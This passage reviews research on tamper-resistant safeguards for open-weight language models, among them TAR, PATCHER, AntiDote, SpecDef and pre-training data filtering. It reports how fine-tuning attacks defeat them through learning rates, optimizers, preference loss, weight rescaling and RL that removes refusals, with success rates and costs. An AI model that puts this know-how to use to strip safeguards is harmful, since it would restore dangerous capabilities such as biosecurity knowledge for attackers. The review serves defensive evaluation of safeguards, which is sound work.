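The developers also tested other changes to the attack, mostly one at a time. The table gives averages over the three sets of requests. The developers report the spread over several seeds only for the standard attack, so differences of a few points in the other results may be due to chance.

| Change to the standard attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
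|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Short warm-up of the learning rate | 38.9% | 23.9% |
| Decaying learning rate | 39.8% | 28.0% |
| Twice the learning rate | 57.3% | 44.7% |
| Five times the learning rate | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| Ten times the learning rate | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| RMSProp optimizer | 55.7% | 44.9% |
| Muon optimizer | 7.1% | 4.0% |
| Preference loss, mild version | 40.7% | 42.1% |
| Preference loss, stronger version | 46.8% | 44.6% |

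Doubling the learning rate more than doubled PATCHER's ASR. With an Adam-type optimizer, this doubles the maximum distance each weight can move, as would doubling the attack to 4,000 steps. Yet PATCHER held up well when the developers only added steps. Either the extra steps moved the weights little overall, perhaps because they partly cancelled out, or larger steps are harder to resist for some other reason. At ten times the original rate, ASR fell slightly for both models, possibly because such large steps also made them less able to give complete answers.

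Learning-rate schedules mattered much less. A longer warm-up combined with a decaying rate had made attacks on TAR reliable, but each change alone had only a mild effect on PATCHER.

The preference loss trains a model to favour a harmful answer over its own refusal, which makes complying more likely and refusing less likely. PATCHER's simulated attacks only make complying more likely, so they did not prepare the model for this loss. During an attack that used it, the probability of safe responses fell sharply after about 500 steps, and PATCHER ended up no better than ordinary safety training.

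The low ASR with Muon, a newer optimizer, shows little about PATCHER because the attack was also weak against ordinary safety training. *DETER* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning works less well when the optimizer differs from the one used in pre-training, and reports that an AdamW attacker was slower against its own models, which were pre-trained with Muon. The reverse mismatch may have weakened the Muon attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Muon also scales its updates differently from AdamW, so a learning rate that suits one can be far too low for the other. With RMSProp, which is closer to AdamW, the ASR against PATCHER was 44.9%.

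Parameter-efficient fine-tuning shows the same problem with weak attacks. At the standard learning rate and the smaller of two adapter sizes, ASR was 0.7% for PATCHER and only 1.3% for ordinary safety training. At five times that rate, the figures were 61.0% and 67.5%. PATCHER's developers propose adding simulated attacks with other learning rates, optimizers and losses to training, much as Tamirisa and colleagues improved TAR by adding an attack that had beaten it.

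### Generating the attack without a path

A defender can also skip the simulated steps. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025) trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce harmful weight changes directly. The hypernetwork takes as input the defended model's internal activations on a harmful request. For each layer it targets, it outputs two small matrices whose product is the change to that layer's weights. LoRA, a parameter-efficient fine-tuning method, produces changes of the same form.

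Training alternates between the two networks. While the defended model stays fixed, the hypernetwork learns to produce changes that make the model prefer a harmful answer to a safe one. Then the hypernetwork stays fixed, and the model learns to prefer the safe answer with those changes in place. A separate loss, calculated without the changes, preserves the model's usefulness.

This method has no training horizon, because the hypernetwork produces a complete weight change at once. It also needs no first-order meta-gradient, since the defender can calculate the gradient through the hypernetwork. On a 12-billion-parameter model, training took 3.17 hours, compared with 5.35 for TAR. The generated changes may not closely resemble those of a long attack, because a real attack that updates every weight is not limited to the restricted form that the hypernetwork produces.

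Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote on ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on data that was 20% harmful, the protected models gave unsafe responses 5.1% to 9.8% of the time, compared with 31.5% to 44.2% for ordinary fine-tuned models. On a 3-billion-parameter model, giving the hypernetwork a fixed encoding of the request instead of the model's activations raised the share of unsafe responses from 5.7% to 33.1%. They conclude that the simulated attacker has to adapt as the defense improves. PATCHER's results are consistent with this, since its defense was weaker when the attack vectors were older.

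These results are limited evidence about long attacks, because Booster, which simulates only one harmful step, did almost as well as AntiDote in the same test. On Llama-3.1-8B, 8.8% of Booster's responses were unsafe, compared with 5.9% for AntiDote and 28.5% for TAR. But in PATCHER's main test, Booster did no better than ordinary safety training, with an attack success rate of 57.4% on AdvBench. If simulating one step is enough to resist the attack in the AntiDote study, resisting it doesn't show whether AntiDote would withstand a much harder one.

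Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested Booster and five other defenses against a longer attack. None of the six simulates more than one step of fine-tuning. The attack used parameter-efficient fine-tuning on 9,000 harmful examples, 45 times as many as in PATCHER's standard attack, for 3,375 steps. Across four models and three learning rates, all 72 defended models were more harmful after the attack than at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, so the 72 include some models whose defenses mostly held.

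On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defenses made almost no difference. The defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one with 0.528. The clearest exception was a defense called VAA on the model Zephyr, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069. But that model was also less capable at release, with an accuracy of 42.5% on general questions instead of 66.4%. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once and did not test TAR, PATCHER or AntiDote. Their results show that protection can last poorly when training simulates one attack step or none. Running the same attack on PATCHER would be a good test of whether simulating 300 steps works better.

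*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the best tamper resistance has lasted only around several hundred steps in tests by other researchers, although developers often report much more. It also raises the possibility of running tamper-resistance training for much longer, or during pre-training. *DETER* tries the second option, suppressing the restricted knowledge while the model is still learning it rather than simulating attacks on a finished model.

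## How much does the attacker gain by moving last?

A defender who simulates longer or more varied attacks still has to choose them before publishing the weights. The attacker chooses an attack afterwards, and can inspect the finished weights and often read a paper explaining how the defender trained them.

Let $F(\theta, a)$ be the tamper-resistance loss after attack $a$ on weights $\theta$, which is high when the safeguard has failed. TAR lowers the average of $F$ over the simulated attacks, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$. The attacker looks for the highest value among all the attacks they can carry out, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{att}}$. If these include every simulated attack, then for any weights

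$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}[F(\theta, a)] \;\leq\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}} F(\theta, a) \;\leq\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{att}}} F(\theta, a)$$

The left-hand inequality holds because an average can't exceed the largest value in it, and the right-hand one holds because adding options to a set can't lower its maximum. So the worst attack available is always at least as harmful as the average that TAR trains on. A defender could train against the worst simulated attack instead, but would close only the left-hand gap.

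The inequality does not show how large either gap is. It also holds only if the attacker can run the simulated attacks. Anyone with a suitable computer can run 64 steps, but if the defender simulates attacks with restricted texts that nobody else has, the attacker may be unable to run some of those attacks.

To see what the order of moves is worth, suppose the attacker had to announce an attack first, and the defender could then choose weights to resist it. The attacker's gain from moving last is the difference between the two outcomes:

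$$\min_{\theta} \max_{a} F(\theta, a) \;-\; \max_{a} \min_{\theta} F(\theta, a) \;\geq\; 0$$

Here $\theta$ ranges only over weights that keep the model useful. Nobody can calculate this difference for a language model, but the attack that Tamirisa and colleagues patched before release gives a rough idea of its size. Simulating that attack in training lowered forget accuracy after the attack by 29 percentage points.

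### Distribution shift by choice

An attacker on an open-weight model chooses the distribution shift that a safeguard faces, so if the safeguard resists 95% of possible attacks, the attacker will look for one of the other 5%. Elsewhere in machine learning, distribution shift is usually accidental. A classifier trained on scans from one hospital may do worse at another because the patients differ, but its average performance is still informative because nobody selected those patients to defeat it.

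An attacker can guide this search by studying the defended model. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined the weights and gradients of seven defended models, including one trained with TAR. They suspected that the defenses flatten the attacker's loss in the directions that matter for the attack, so that ordinary training steps achieve little. To test this, they rescaled parts of each model to make the loss steeper without changing the model's answers, then repeated an attack that all seven had withstood for 510 steps.

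Six of the models now averaged more than 60% on biosecurity questions after 23 to 196 steps. The TAR model resisted better, averaging 51%, and at least one of its runs damaged the model so badly that it counts as a failed attack. The rescaling also made fine-tuning the unprotected model five times as fast, so it probably works partly like a higher learning rate. But the attackers chose the rescaling because of what they found in the defended weights, and a defender who has already released the model can't respond.

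### Weights that cannot be recalled

Before release, the defender can move last too. While developing TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues found attacks that broke intermediate versions, added them to their tests, and changed the training in response. After release, changing the training doesn't protect the copies people already have. When TAR's developers replaced their first biosecurity checkpoint, anyone who had the old one could keep it, and an attacker would have had no reason to switch.

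A safeguard therefore has to resist attacks that nobody has invented yet. Let $\mathcal{A}_t$ be the attacks known at time $t$. As long as nobody forgets an attack, this set never shrinks, so the maximum of $F$ over it can never fall. Cheaper computing also adds to the set by making longer attacks affordable. TAR's results on 26 test attacks show only how the safeguard did against methods its developers had thought of when they ran the tests.

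However, the harm from a broken safeguard can decrease over time, because attackers gain little by breaking it once other models offer the same abilities. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assessed OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss before its release in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They gave more weight than in earlier releases to how much the model would add to existing risks, because OpenAI could do so little after releasing it. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. This argument would not apply to the first open-weight model that reaches a dangerous level of ability.

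### What an attacker can afford

A safeguard can be breakable and still succeed, if breaking it costs more than the attacker can pay. Let $c(a)$ be the cost of an attack in money, data and skill. The safeguard holds against an attacker with budget $B$ if

$$\min_{a \text{ succeeds}} c(a) > B$$

Moving last helps here too, because the attacker can choose the cheapest attack that works. It makes no difference how expensive the others are.

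Wallace and colleagues assume a much stronger attacker than the one in TAR's 500-step threat model. Their attacker has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. Both threat models exclude attackers who could train a comparable model from scratch.

*Deep Ignorance*, the paper on filtering pre-training data, ran attacks of up to 10,000 steps on models with 6.9 billion parameters. These took about 17 hours on two GPUs. Even if each run took that long, it used 34 GPU-hours, or $340 at an assumed price of $10 per GPU-hour. By this rough estimate, $1 million would pay for about 2,900 runs. The larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion parameters and costs more to train, but even at a hundred times the price per run, the same budget would cover about 30 attacks,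 each 20 times as long as TAR's limit.

The assumed attacker could also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own responses instead of training it to imitate given ones. Wallace and colleagues used it to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving general ability. Their experiment didn't test TAR or a similar defense, since gpt-oss had only ordinary safety training. But neither TAR nor PATCHER simulates reinforcement learning, so a defender expecting this attacker would be relying on resistance to an unfamiliar kind of training as well as a longer attack.

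OpenAI in effect estimated how dangerous an attacker could make the model, instead of relying on the safeguard to last. Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could and found that overall it remained less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk threshold. This finding contributed to the decision to release the model, although a stronger attack could still exist. The same reasoning would not justify releasing a model whose worst case is unacceptable. At the time, OpenAI was already treating one closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology.

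Making an attack require a lot of skill protects a model less than it seems to, because one capable attacker can do the work for everyone else. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, which others can download and use without any fine-tuning skills.

Rosati and colleagues tested how much TAR slows an attacker. They attacked a TAR model and an unprotected model with AdamW at five learning rates, counted the steps until accuracy on biosecurity questions passed 60%, and averaged the counts over three runs.

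| Learning rate | Steps, unprotected model | Steps, TAR model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 93 | not reached in 510 | over 5 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 126 | 4.2 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 | 76 | 3.8 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 66 | 3.3 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 66 | 6.6 |

TAR made the attack roughly three to seven times as long, which is a real effect but adds very little work for the attacker. At the highest learning rate, the safeguard failed after about as many steps as TAR simulates, even though that rate lies between the two used in the simulations. Length can't explain this failure, so the data, the batch size or some other difference in the procedure must have mattered. An attacker can choose all of these.

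The unprotected model started at only 48.2% on this test, so it also had to learn something to pass 60%. Some of the TAR model's improvement may likewise have come from learning to answer the questions better rather than from recovering suppressed knowledge.

### Limits on slowing the attacker down

Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit on defenses that make fine-tuning slow. Their argument starts from the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its gradient changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, large steps overshoot and increase the loss. If $L$ is an upper bound on the curvature, the standard safe learning rate for gradient descent is $1/L$, so a very large $L$ means the attacker must take very small steps. A defender who makes $L$ large enough can make those steps too small to change the weights at the computer's numerical precision.

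Their method, SpecDef, does this without simulating any attacks. It multiplies the largest singular values of some weight matrices by a factor such as 10,000, and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. (A singular value is the amount by which a matrix stretches its input in a particular direction.) With a factor of 10,000 on an 8-billion-parameter model, every relearning run at all five learning rates ruined the model within about 10 steps. The defense hardly changed the model's general ability before the attack, but it also prevents honest users from fine-tuning the model.

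The result holds only for attackers who don't adapt to the defense. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker can spread the inflated factor over additional layers, again without changing the output. If the largest singular value in a network of $n$ layers is $M$, then adding at most $(k-1)n$ layers is enough to reduce it to $M^{1/k}$. With $M$ equal to one million and $k = 3$, it falls to 100. To bring it down to a manageable value $r$, the attacker needs

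$$k \geq \frac{\ln M}{\ln r}$$

Squaring $M$ therefore only doubles the required $k$, and the size of the attacker's model grows in proportion to $k$. On a small model with every layer protected, undoing a factor of 100,000 took about four times as many parameters. Undoing a factor of 10 million took about ten times as many and raised the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases are upper limits on what the attacker needs, because the theorem does not rule out more efficient attacks.

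A companion theorem shows that a defender can raise the curvature without limit while preserving the model's output only through the weight matrices, where the attacker can reverse it. The theorem assumes a feed-forward network, inputs of limited size, and activation functions (the fixed operations between layers) that don't magnify their inputs much and have similarly limited derivatives. Rosati and colleagues argue that the result extends to common architectures under mild further conditions.

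It is less clear whether any of this applies to TAR. In their main text, Rosati and colleagues apply the limit to every defense that tries to maximize the time an attack takes. That requires ruling out the other ways to slow an attack, such as trapping it in a local optimum, which was the goal of the early papers. They give reasons to think such traps are rare and very hard to find, but they don't prove that a defender can't create one.

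TAR also does not meet the theorems' definition of a defense. It deliberately changes the model's outputs, and Rosati and colleagues found no inflated singular values in the TAR model or the other defended models. In an appendix, they accept that their framework does not rule out existing defenses as a class. They suggest that these defenses instead flatten the loss locally, which would fit the plateaus seen in attacks on TAR.

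Tests of this idea on TAR had mixed results. Sophia, an optimizer that adjusts its steps to the curvature of the loss, raised accuracy to 62% in 86 steps at its lowest learning rate. AdaHessian, a similar optimizer, ruined the TAR model at every learning rate tested, leaving accuracy near chance. There is strong evidence that attackers can overcome meta-learned resistance in practice, but no proof that it must fail.

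### Knowledge the model never learned

*Deep Ignorance* instead removes text about the restricted subject before pre-training so that the model never learns it. If this works, the attacker has no suppressed knowledge to recover.

The researchers trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A less strict version sent flagged documents from the last stage of training to a classifier, which put some back. The models' general ability did not fall noticeably, and filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

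The fine-tuning attacks trained on 305 million tokens in two passes through a collection of restricted biology papers. They ran for up to 10,000 steps at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, with two runs updating all weights and two using LoRA. The filtered models resisted throughout. At batch size 16, a 10,000-step attack processes 160,000 examples, five times as many as a 500-step attack on TAR. With an Adam-type optimizer, it could also move each weight up to ten times as far.

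Fine-tuning the filtered models on unrelated encyclopedia text did not bring back any restricted knowledge either. The same training quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles a finished model's internal activations on harmful text. These results support the view that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, and filtering removes one of the attacker's easiest options. The researchers did not test TAR, which they considered resource-intensive and delicate.

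If the knowledge is absent, the attacker gains less by moving last. The attacker can still choose the best optimizer and learning rate, but these choices only make learning more efficient and can't supply the missing knowledge. Data may then cost more than computation. The researchers note that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, whereas creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000. They think a truly hazardous collection could be harder to assemble, but they don't know how good it would have to be for an attack to work.

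The attacker can also put the information in the prompt instead of training the model on it. Filtered models did well on questions when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied passages. An attacker who already has the right passage may not gain much from the model, though a capable model could still help them apply it.

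Rosati and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with resistance lasting 10,000 steps. They attacked a model trained with the stronger filter, and its score on biosecurity questions passed 60% after an average of 126 steps at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$. At $1 \times 10^{-5}$ the score reached only 47.6% in 510 steps, but with larger effective batches it passed 60% in about 200.

Part of the discrepancy may come from the test questions. *Deep Ignorance* found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard biosecurity test. It therefore used only questions that three other models had failed to guess from the answer options alone, plus a version of the test that scored each answer separately. A filtered model could improve on the standard test partly by learning such shortcuts, but the longest-answer rule alone would not take it past 60%. Scoring Rosati and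 colleagues' attacks on the stricter questions would show how much biology the model had learned.

OpenAI's partial filtering had less encouraging results. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss, for which OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets, with o4-mini, which had the full amount. After both were trained not to refuse, they performed about equally well on biology. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can learn a great deal from the remaining half.

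Filtering training data also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. A model needs specific facts to answer a question about virology, but it can learn to comply with harmful requests from many kinds of examples, so an attacker trying to remove refusals would still have plenty to train on.
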